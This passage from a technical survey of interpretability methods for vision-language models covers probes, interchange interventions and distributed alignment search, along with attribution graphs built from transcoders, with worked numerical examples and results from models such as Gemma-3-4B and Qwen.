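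A direction computed from the difference between navigation and Boolean prompts was also selective in Chameleon-30B, by 6.3 points on tasks not used to compute it. But the three spatial tasks changed by only 0.3 points on average, while the two control tasks improved by 6.0. Selectivity can therefore be positive even when the intervention does not harm the tasks that supposedly depend on the direction, so a graph should record the changes in those tasks and in the control tasks separately.

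Only concentration can be computed from stored activations alone. Measuring the other two requires interventions, so researchers can use them to help explain a mismatch afterwards, but not to decide in advance which probe to trust.

"Spatial reasoning" is too narrow a label for the node that represents this direction, because removing the direction also impaired other abilities. In Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy fell from 100% to 29% on recalling colours and materials from a written description, a task that involved no spatial relations. In the 8B model, accuracy fell from 96% to 44% on tracking an object's colour through 12 changes.

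### When a probe was a good guide

Probes were most successful at finding where to intervene on local, visible properties. They could read a node's shape and colour from positions near the node, the model answered questions about these properties well above chance, and overwriting those positions did much more damage than overwriting random ones. This held in the middle and late encoder and the early language model, until the text positions had their own copy of the information.

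The probe also has to distinguish values of the property within a single task, because a probe that separates two kinds of prompt can succeed from vocabulary alone. Using diagrams without node A and training probes only on navigation prompts were both ways to test this. If a probe passes, researchers still have to intervene on its direction and compare the effect with that of random changes of equal size before the direction can become a node with an arrow to the answer.

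An arrow in the causal graph may describe only one kind of intervention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on coloured objects by 75.7 points, while amplifying it or adding more of it at that layer changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any task. Neither result could have been predicted from the probe's 54% accuracy.

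## Matching high-level variables to linear subspaces

A researcher who trains a probe first finds a direction, then has to work out what the model does with it. Causal abstraction instead starts with a small, readable algorithm, such as the four-node graph for the cup question. To test the algorithm, the researcher takes the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds one of its variables and swaps that part between two inputs.

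### From an algorithm to a prediction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$, stores the result somewhere, and then adds $z$. To test a candidate location, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activations at that location from the second run into the first. This form of activation patching is called an interchange intervention. If the location holds $x + y$, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input.

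However, this pair of inputs cannot rule out similar hypotheses. A location that holds $y + z$ would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, and so would one that holds $x + z$. With (4, 6, 8) as the second input, the output would be 13 for $x + y$, 15 for $y + z$ and 14 for $x + z$. Geiger and colleagues require a match on every pair of inputs, which would distinguish these hypotheses, but a thousand possible inputs form a million pairs. For a larger model, researchers can test only a sample, so they need pairs on which the competing algorithms give different outputs.

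The same method works for images. Suppose each photograph shows two cups, and the question is about the colour of the left or right cup. A plausible algorithm has three variables: the colour $L$ of the left cup, the colour $R$ of the right cup, and the side $Q$ named in the question. It outputs $L$ if $Q$ is "left" and $R$ otherwise.

The base input has a red cup on the left, a blue cup on the right, and a question about the left cup. The source input has a green cup on the left, a black cup on the right, and a question about the right cup.

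| Variables copied from the source into the base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| None | Red |
| $L$ | Green |
| $R$ | Red |
| $Q$ | Blue |
| $R$ and $Q$ | Black |

If the image tokens on the left cup hold $L$ after layer 5, copying their hidden states from the source should change the answer from red to green. A location that holds the model's final answer would fail this test, because copying it would give black. The recovery rate in ordinary patching measures only how far the answer moves from one known output towards another, whereas the predicted answer in this test can be one that neither input produces.

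Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathrm{Network}(b_n;\ \text{location} \leftarrow s_n) = \mathrm{Algorithm}(b_n;\ V \leftarrow V(s_n))\,\Big]$$

Here $b_n$ is the base input, $s_n$ is the source input, and $V$ is the variable under test. If half the questions ask about the right cup, copying $L$ should not change the answer in half the tests, so the baseline IIA, for a location with no effect, is 50%.

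Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two text models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A program generated the sentence pairs and labeled them using a tree-shaped algorithm. A BERT-based model with 88% accuracy partly followed the algorithm's structure, while a simpler model with 46% accuracy did not.

### Learning a subspace

A network may mix several variables in the same neurons. Suppose colours are coded as numbers and two neurons hold $L + R$ and $L - R$. The base has $L = 1$ and $R = 2$, so its hidden state is (3, −1). The source has $L = 5$ and $R = 3$, so its hidden state is (8, 2). Copying only $L$ from the source into the base should give $L = 5$ and $R = 2$, or (7, 3). Copying the first neuron gives (8, −1), which corresponds to $L = 3.5$ and $R = 4.5$, and copying the second gives (3, 2), which is also wrong.

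Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees separates the variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a later method from Geiger's group, learns such a rotation. It then swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and rotates back, which amounts to

$$h' = h_b + UU^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states for the base and the source, and the $k$ columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. In the example, $U$ is the single column $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the result is (7, 3), as required. During training the model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable after each swap. The researcher chooses $k$ in advance, although a variant called Boundless DAS learns it as well.

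In the earlier two-coordinate example, DAS would not choose the direction that gave perfect probe accuracy, because swapping along it never changes the output. However, DAS needs a large amount of labelled data. Each training example consists of a base input, a source input and the algorithm's answer after the swap, so the researcher has to know the relevant variables for both inputs. Labelling these variables is laborious for photographs, though easy for pictures drawn by a program.

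Training takes many runs even for tiny networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 1.28 million training swaps for a network with 16 neurons per layer and repeated them up to 50 times, for a maximum of 64 million intervened runs. In Gemma-3-4B, a rotation of one hidden state has 6.6 million entries, and each layer and position needs its own. A rotation of all 256 image tokens together would have about 430 billion. Learning only the $k$ directions to swap reduces the larger rotation to 655,360 entries per direction, but the researcher still has to generate the training pairs and train a new subspace for each layer.

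### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in 2024 that a subspace can pass the interchange test without being part of the model's normal computation. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, changing a subspace can alter the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature.

A network with three coordinates is enough to produce the effect. Let $x$ be 1 if the photograph contains a cup and 0 otherwise, and let

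$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$, although $h_1$ tracks the cup perfectly. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is 0 on every photograph, so this pathway is dormant. The pathway the model actually uses runs through $h_3$.

Now suppose the base has no cup, the source has one, and we swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no $h_3$ component. The two hidden states differ along this direction because they differ in $h_1$, and the swap adds $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ to the base. The output rises from 0 to 1, just as it does when we swap $h_3$. The swap also works when the base and source trade roles, so both subspaces have an IIA of 100% and the DAS objective doesn't favor the right one.

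Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. The second point seems right for this example. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ controls the output, so a graph used only to predict the result of this swap can include it. But a graph meant to explain how the model answers ordinary questions should leave it out, because $h_2$ plays no part in those answers.

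Swapping the pieces separately exposes the problem here, because swapping only $h_1$ or only $h_2$ leaves the output unchanged, while swapping only $h_3$ changes it. In a real model, the researcher doesn't know how to split the subspace into such pieces, but can at least check whether the swap pushes any activation outside its usual range.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation can pick out a pathway that the model doesn't use. With a more flexible map, the researcher can create one. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function $\phi$, which converts a hidden state into new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to an ordinary hidden state. They proved that some choice of $\phi$ then matches any network to any algorithm perfectly, under five assumptions:

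- The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer, and so the same answer as the algorithm, on every input when nobody intervenes.

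The second and third assumptions are the least obvious. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second. They concede that the third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to produce certain words, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The proof treats $\phi$ as a lookup table. Countably many inputs produce only countably many hidden states, which leaves almost all of the continuous space unused. The map first gives each of these hidden states a set of coordinates, each of which uniquely identifies the state on its own, like a serial number. Any single coordinate is then enough to determine the value of any variable in the algorithm.

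After a swap, one coordinate holds the source's serial number and another still holds the base's, and together they determine the algorithm's answer. The proof then picks an unused hidden state that makes the network give that answer, and defines $\phi^{-1}$ to map the swapped coordinates to that state. An unused state is always available because a small enough change to a hidden state leaves the top answer the same, so each answer has a whole region of states that produce it. In the cup example, the map itself would look up that the left cup in the source is green and send the network to some state that outputs "green", so the network need not have stored the two colours separately.

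#### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. They used reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps and measured IIA on swaps held out from training. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and has to decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither, rather than in only one. With a rotation, the variables for whether each pair is equal were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With a nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the small network had random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%.

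The second task, given to Pythia language models, was another version of working out who received the drink. The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the first-named person was the giver. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps also matched the algorithm to the 31-million and 70-million versions. With random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The random networks break the fifth assumption because they can't do the task. That assumption matters only without a swap, when applying $\phi$ and then $\phi^{-1}$ changes nothing. After a swap, the map can add information needed for the task that is missing from the network.

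Two results show that the theorem's map is not always easy to learn. In the equality task, one algorithm stored a copy of the first vector, and its IIA stayed near 50% regardless of the map used. A nonlinear map could fit this algorithm almost perfectly on 1,000 training swaps but not on 1.28 million, which suggests memorisation. In the language task, the map failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. A researcher could apply the same check to images by training on some colours or objects and testing on others.

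### What linearity adds and what it misses

In the lookup table, the map can send every pair of inputs to a separate destination. With a rotation, the destination is always $h_b + UU^\top(h_s - h_b)$, where the researcher chooses $U$ once and the two hidden states determine the rest. The linear test can therefore fail, which makes passing it informative. If thousands of new swaps give the predicted answers, the later layers must already respond correctly to the subspace that $U$ defines.

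The results from training support this. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training and even before it began. The linear map, a rotation, approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Its IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy but was sometimes higher, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Earlier studies had also found above-chance results in untrained models, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline for any reported IIA.

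Linearity is still an assumption about how the model stores information, and it can be wrong. The circle of weekdays is not a problem by itself, because a two-dimensional subspace contains the whole circle and swapping it moves the whole variable. Trouble starts when two variables share a space in a nonlinear way. Suppose a model represents colour in two coordinates, with hue as the angle and saturation as the distance from the centre:

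$$h = (r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$$

The base is a pale red at (1, 0), and the source is a vivid green at (0, 2). Copying only the saturation should give a vivid red at (2, 0). No one-dimensional swap does this, because the required change is along the first axis, and swapping along that axis gives (0, 0). Swapping both coordinates copies the hue as well. A researcher would find a low IIA and might conclude that the model doesn't represent saturation, even though the model represents it nonlinearly.

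A low score with a rotation is therefore ambiguous, and a high score with a very flexible map means little. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma and leave the map to be chosen case by case. One could allow slightly more flexible maps and compare how much flexibility trained and untrained networks need, but they offer no principle for how much to allow.

### Spatial order in vision-language models

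Swapping whole hidden states avoids having to choose a map, if the two inputs differ in the right ways. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this in five models, including Gemma-3-4B. In the simplest pictures, three coloured squares are in a row or a column, and the model has to name the colour of the square on one side of the middle one. The paper reports the average probability of the predicted answer instead of the share of tests passed, so 0.6 could mean a clear success in 60% of tests or an uncertain answer in all of them.

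They first swapped the hidden state at the last token between inputs with different colours and different questions. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the swap had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20 to 22, it made the model name the base picture's colour at the position the source question asked about, as copying $Q$ would in the cup example. From layer 23 on, the model gave the source's answer. The last token therefore holds a position first and a colour later, and a graph should have a separate node for each. All five models showed the same sequence, though in different layers.

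#### The encoder's contribution

To find where the position information comes from, Cui and colleagues swapped image tokens as they left the vision encoder. They replaced the left part of the base picture with the right part of another picture, and the right part with the left. They chose the second picture so that the square in each region stayed the same colour. The red square on the left was still red, but its vectors came from a red square on the right.

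Swapping only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer. Swapping strips that also contained the background above and below the squares made the model switch to the colour on the opposite side. Linear probes trained on the squares could also read the position from background tokens in the same strip. So the encoder spreads position information well beyond the objects, and a graph with nodes only for the objects' tokens would miss much of it.

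The smaller swap could fail even if the squares' own tokens contain position information. After that swap, the squares and the background give conflicting positions, and the model may follow the larger group. Swapping the background alone would help to test this explanation.

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) swaps activations between pictures with different spatial relations and, as a control, between pictures with the same relation but different attributes. If the swapped activations carry the relation and little else, only the first kind of swap should change the model's answer about the relation.

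#### The language model's contribution

Cui and colleagues then tried to remove the encoder's position information. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square that stood alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with those of an empty picture. The table gives accuracy before and after these replacements. Guessing would give 0.33. The shapes and objects are arranged like the squares.

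| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

Accuracy mostly stayed above chance. The language model can still infer the tokens' order from their places in the sequence. In this condition, swapping only the squares' tokens did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. Single ablations do not reveal this kind of backup. However, the drop in accuracy may overstate the encoder's normal contribution, because all three replacement tokens come from the middle of a picture and so give the language model misleading position information rather than none.

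Pixtral is an exception. Swapping strips had no effect at the encoder's output or in the first seven layers of its language model, and worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which the language model builds its own order after the removal. Pixtral therefore seems to get little usable order from its encoder, which may explain its poor accuracy on the original pictures. In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the encoder's final output also had no effect, but the swap worked from layer 1 of the language model. The language model receives further encoder features in its first layers, so the later onset does not mean that it computed the order itself.

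#### Two kinds of position

"Position" can mean a square's place in the row or its coordinate in the picture. Cui and colleagues separated the two by shifting the whole row, so that the same coordinate belonged to the last square in one picture and the first in another. They then swapped a strip between such pictures. In one example, the swap should change the answer from blue to red if the strip encodes order, and from blue to green if it encodes coordinates. At the encoder's output, both answers had substantial probability. After the researchers removed the encoder's information, the language model's own representation gave almost only the answer based on order. A single node for position would therefore merge two variables that respond differently to the same intervention.

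For Gemma-3-4B, the result held only for horizontal rows. With vertical columns, swapping the encoder's output did not change the answer, so the graph's arrow from encoder to answer applies only to rows.

#### Natural photographs

Photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect, so Cui and colleagues steered the models instead. They added the probes' position directions to all image tokens in COCO photographs when the models answered questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. This corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 9.6% and 13.1% for random directions.

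Those figures use the best steering strength for each question, which a user could not know in advance. When Cui and colleagues chose one strength on some errors and tested it on others, the results were weaker. On left–right questions, steering Gemma-3-4B with the position directions corrected 9 of 41 errors, while random directions corrected 7. The difference was clearer on above–below questions, where the position directions corrected 6 of 21 errors and random directions corrected none. This is odd, because swapping the encoder's output had failed for vertical arrangements in the same model. The steering result therefore does not confirm that the graph from the coloured squares also describes how Gemma-3-4B handles photographs.

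## Attribution graphs over sparse features

Attribution graphs are built from many candidate features, which a separate network learns from the model's activations without labels. The researcher therefore doesn't have to name the variables in advance, as probes and interchange interventions require, but does have to find out what the features mean afterward. For a given prompt, a program computes which features are active and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. The resulting graph describes a modified model in which learned approximations replace the MLPs.

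### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate features in superposition by rewriting an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, but nearly all of them are zero on any input. Each entry is a sparse feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ (the encoder vector) determines when it is active, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ (the decoder vector) is what it adds to the reconstruction. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping $z$ sparse, either by penalizing large $z$ or by zeroing all but the $k$ largest entries.

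*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this objective does not reward readable features. A person or a language model has to label each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers usually check whether the label predicts when the feature is active, but a label for something merely correlated with the feature can pass this check.

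A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but a causal graph also needs to show how features at one point produce features at the next. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explains that an autoencoder feature's influence is hard to trace through the MLP in between because the feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

A transcoder has the same architecture but a different target. It receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

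$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation. Only the residual stream, attention and normalisation then remain between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one. Transcoders seem to be almost as accurate as sparse autoencoders. In Gemma-3-4B, transcoders left 4.9% of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained and sparse autoencoders left 4.8% (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*).

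With one transcoder per layer, a concept that persists through ten layers can appear as ten nearly identical nodes. Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, let a feature write to its own layer and to every later one:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MLP}}_{m} = \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to m}\,z_\ell + b_m$$

A cross-layer transcoder for a 34-layer model needs 595 decoder matrices instead of 34. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained one for a 16-layer Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression.

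The extra decoders can also make a graph too simple. Suppose feature $A$ in layer 3 causes feature $B$ in layer 9, and $B$ determines the output of the MLP in layer 10. If $A$ predicts $B$ well, a cross-layer transcoder can produce that output directly from $A$, and the graph then has an arrow that skips $B$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found preliminary evidence of a problem like this in two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

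### Replacement models and error nodes

Exchanging every MLP for its transcoder gives the replacement model. Its errors accumulate, because a small mistake in layer 1 changes the input to layer 2 and so on. To explain a particular prompt, researchers therefore record what each transcoder missed when the original model processed it:

$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$$

Each of these differences becomes an error node in the graph. The program also adds the differences back as constants in what Mazur and colleagues call the local replacement model, so that its output on this prompt exactly matches the original model's.

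This agreement is no evidence that the transcoders are good, because transcoders that always returned zero would also give the right output, with the error nodes supplying everything the MLPs compute. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced further back. The graph also treats the errors as constants, but in the real model they would change whenever an intervention changed the input to the MLP.

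It is therefore useful to know how much of the graph runs through error nodes. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 for their text-only models, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence from input to output passes through features. Mazur and colleagues traced features in FLUX.1[schnell], an open image generator that keeps text and image positions in separate streams in its early layers. Other features accounted for 84% of the value of a target text feature, but only 46% for a target image feature. For image features, error nodes accounted for 30%, which includes branches that the search did not explore, and the model's input accounted for 12%. Pruning removed the rest.

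### The strength of an edge

With the MLPs replaced, two nonlinear steps remain between a feature and a later one: the softmax in attention and the rescaling in normalisation. The program fixes both at the values they had on the prompt. Everything between the two features is then linear, and the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; d_s^\top\, J\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the encoder vector of the target. $J$ is the Jacobian that maps a change at the source's position and layer to the resulting change at the target's, with attention and normalisation frozen. Yang and colleagues call the product $d_s^\top J\,e_t$ the virtual weight. $J$ excludes paths through other features, which separate edges represent, so each edge is a direct effect.

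For example, suppose a feature for cups has activation 4 at an image token and decoder vector (2, 0). An attention head at the last position gives that token a weight of 0.5 and otherwise copies the vector unchanged. A later feature that promotes the answer "yes" has encoder vector (0.5, 1). The edge is then

$$4 \times \big[(2, 0)\cdot 0.5\cdot(0.5, 1)\big] = 2$$

The strengths of the edges into a feature, plus a constant, add up exactly to its pre-activation, the value before the ReLU. In this example, the edge from the cup feature has strength 2. If everything else contributes −0.5, the pre-activation is 1.5. Removing the cup feature lowers the pre-activation to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the activation falls by 1.5 rather than 2.

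### What frozen attention leaves out

The sums are exact only for the prompt being analyzed. Even on that prompt, a large intervention can activate a feature that the graph doesn't contain.

Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. For example, a model is shown the photograph with a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right, and is asked the colour of the left one. If the last position gives a weight of 0.9 to the left cup and 0.1 to the right, the graph has a strong arrow from "red" to the answer and a weak one from "blue". The word "left" causes the 0.9 weight, but no arrow connects them because the program treats the weight as a constant. Changing "left" to "right" would change the real model's answer, but the graph would not predict this.

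Mazur et al. and Draye et al. both list frozen attention as a limitation. It is probably more serious for questions about images than for factual recall, because answering a question about one object among several depends on attention to select the right image tokens.

### Tracing circuits in Gemma-3-4B

Yang and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-3-4B with one transcoder for each of its 34 layers. Each transcoder had about 164,000 features, 64 times the dimension of the hidden state, and kept at most 48 active at a time. They trained the transcoders on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet, and 72,000 images with questions and answers. The transcoders covered only the language model, so the graphs begin with the image tokens and do not explain how the vision encoder produced them.

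| Step | Computation on H100 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | 60 hours on 8 GPUs (480 GPU-hours) |
| Computing one graph for a simple question | 20 minutes on 1 GPU |
| Collecting examples to interpret about 1,000 features | 20 GPU-hours |

After training, interpreting a graph therefore takes about 60 times as much computation as building it. Images require a lot of computation because a paragraph of a few hundred tokens can supply hundreds of useful examples of what activates a feature, while the 256 tokens of a plain photograph may supply no more than one. The researchers saved time by interpreting only the features that appeared in a graph. They also added small sets of relevant pictures, such as 30 photographs of sea otters for the sea otter graph.

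It is not obvious which part of the picture an active feature at an image token responds to, because the encoder has already mixed information across patches. Yang and colleagues estimated the region by multiplying the encoder's attention matrices together, but report that the resulting maps sometimes miss it. People then grouped features with similar functions by hand and added up the edges between groups. The final circuits depend on these judgements, and the researchers note that the amount of human work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

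The researchers found features that responded to both the look of something and its name, but only from about layer 20 onward. In earlier layers, a picture of Mars activated features they labelled "space shuttle", which they interpret as a visual association between planets and spacecraft. The features may instead respond to the black background that photographs of both often have. Testing them on photographs of shuttles in daylight would help distinguish between these explanations.

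#### The Mars and Earth swap

To test a circuit, Yang and colleagues gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars and then with a picture of Earth, and traced a graph for each. Using the Mars picture again, they suppressed the middle-layer features for how Mars looks and activated those for how Earth looks. Later features and the model's answer changed to ones related to Earth.

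This suggests that the middle-layer features influence the answer in the expected direction. However, all the interventions ran on the replacement model, so the original Gemma may respond differently. The researchers evaluated the interventions qualitatively, by inspecting how the predictions changed. They don't report a success rate over many pairs of pictures or a comparison with random features.

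#### The six-fingered hand

Gemma-3-4B miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand as five, and Yang and colleagues describe this error differently in the main text and appendix of their paper. In the main text, they explain that strong hand features activate a circuit for "five", while features for the digit 6 are suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers. In the appendix, they report that they found no feature for "six" or for six objects in the graph, and that the logit for "6" was no higher than for digits such as 7 or 1. They did find a path from the image tokens, through a visual feature that combines a hand with the number five, to the answer "5".

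The appendix supports a simpler explanation, that the model associates hands with the number five and doesn't count the fingers. Yang and colleagues had found features for groups of three objects in an arithmetic example but found nothing similar for the six-fingered hand, so they suspect that the encoder doesn't represent the sixth finger strongly enough.

A missing node is weak evidence that the model lacks the finger count, because that information could be in an error node, in a feature that pruning removed, or in attention weights. A probe trained on the encoder's output to distinguish five fingers from six would test whether the information reaches the language model. Suppressing the hand feature in the original model would test whether that feature causes the answer "5".

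#### Attributions to parts of a picture

Damianos and colleagues trained their own transcoders for the same model on 500 million tokens and used them to rank image patches by their contribution to a word in a caption. Removing the highest-ranked patches lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders did. This is a better test than inspecting the graph because it checks the ranking against the measured effect of removing the patches.

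They also paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant photographs. The graphs for these questions had few connections between the image and the answer. Removing the top-ranked patches also had almost no effect, which they take as a sign that the attributions are specific to visual questions. This second result is less relevant and is weak evidence about the ranking, because removing any patches would have little effect if the model ignores the photograph.

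They also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the graph, using 150 answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated. A classifier based on five graph statistics, such as the distance between connected tokens, reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Reconstruction, replacement and intervention

Papers on transcoders use "faithful" for several measurements. Reconstruction error is the share of the variance of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Replacement accuracy is how well the whole model performs with transcoders in place of MLPs. Agreement under intervention is whether changing a quantity has the same effect in the original model as in the graph. Researchers usually report reconstruction error, but a causal graph requires agreement under intervention.

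Suppose an MLP's output has two coordinates, one with variance 99 that doesn't affect the answer and one with variance 1 that determines it. A transcoder that reproduces only the first coordinate has a reconstruction error of 1% but leads to the wrong answer, while one that reproduces only the second leads to the right answer despite an error of 99%.

A transcoder can also do well on both measures but respond incorrectly to interventions. Suppose an MLP has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are both 1 when a photograph contains a cup and both 0 when it doesn't. The MLP returns $x_1$ and the transcoder returns $x_2$. Their outputs match on every photograph, but setting $x_1$ to 0 on a photograph with a cup changes only the MLP's output.

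#### Vision transformers

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured reconstruction and replacement in CLIP's image encoder. They tried three ways of keeping features sparse: applying a learned threshold to each feature, keeping only the 128 largest positive values, and keeping only the 128 largest values of either sign. The table shows the average share of variance explained and the classification accuracy after replacing all 12 MLPs at every token.

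| Encoder and images | Sparsity rule | Variance explained | Original accuracy | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, COCO | Threshold | 0.897 | 43.1% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B/32, COCO | Largest positive | 0.912 | 43.1% | 39.1% |
| ViT-B/32, COCO | Largest of either sign | 0.893 | 43.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | Threshold | 0.898 | 80.4% | 71.6% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | Largest positive | 0.900 | 80.4% | 68.9% |
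| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-100 | Largest of either sign | 0.850 | 80.4% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Threshold | 0.937 | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Largest positive | 0.937 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Largest of either sign | 0.920 | 66.0% | 56.7% |

On COCO, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the best accuracy after replacement. On CIFAR-100, two transcoders with the same reconstruction differed by almost 4 points in accuracy. Part of the reason is that the researchers measured reconstruction on the original model's activations, while a transcoder in the replacement model receives inputs that contain errors from earlier layers.

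Replacing the MLPs in only the last five layers reduced accuracy much less, leaving it at 80.4% on ImageNet-100 with the largest-positive rule. Replacing them only at the class token, an extra position from which CLIP reads its summary of the picture, left accuracy essentially unchanged, even across all 12 layers. Most of the loss came from replacing the MLPs at the patches, which matters for models such as LLaVA and Gemma-3-4B because they pass the patch vectors to the language model.

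Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested how well the graph identifies important layers. They ranked the source layers by contribution to the final MLP's output and removed the top one, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5% to 74.9%. Keeping only the top four gave 80.6%. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-100, where removing the top layer gave 59.7% and keeping only the top four gave 60.0%. These tests remove parts of the transcoder's own reconstruction, so they do not show whether interventions on the original MLPs would have similar effects.

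#### Transcoder features and neurons

In an October 2026 comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski raised a more basic doubt about the nodes. They found that many features in 13 public text transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models each closely copy a single MLP neuron. In Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" account for more than half of all feature activations in the late layers.

Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that neurons do worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. The comparison is somewhat biased towards neurons, because the researchers trained the map partly to match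 the original predictions. Still, it confirms that some of what a transcoder learns in order to lower its reconstruction error doesn't affect the model's predictions.

They also compared Jacobians, which comes closer to testing interventions. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the MLP's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0 even though the transcoder reconstructs the MLP's output perfectly. For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the real MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together.

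The other features were also less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most features in one had no close match in the other. Only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of a million reappeared, and nearly half of these were neuron features. Two researchers who use the same training method could therefore get graphs with different nodes for the same prompt.

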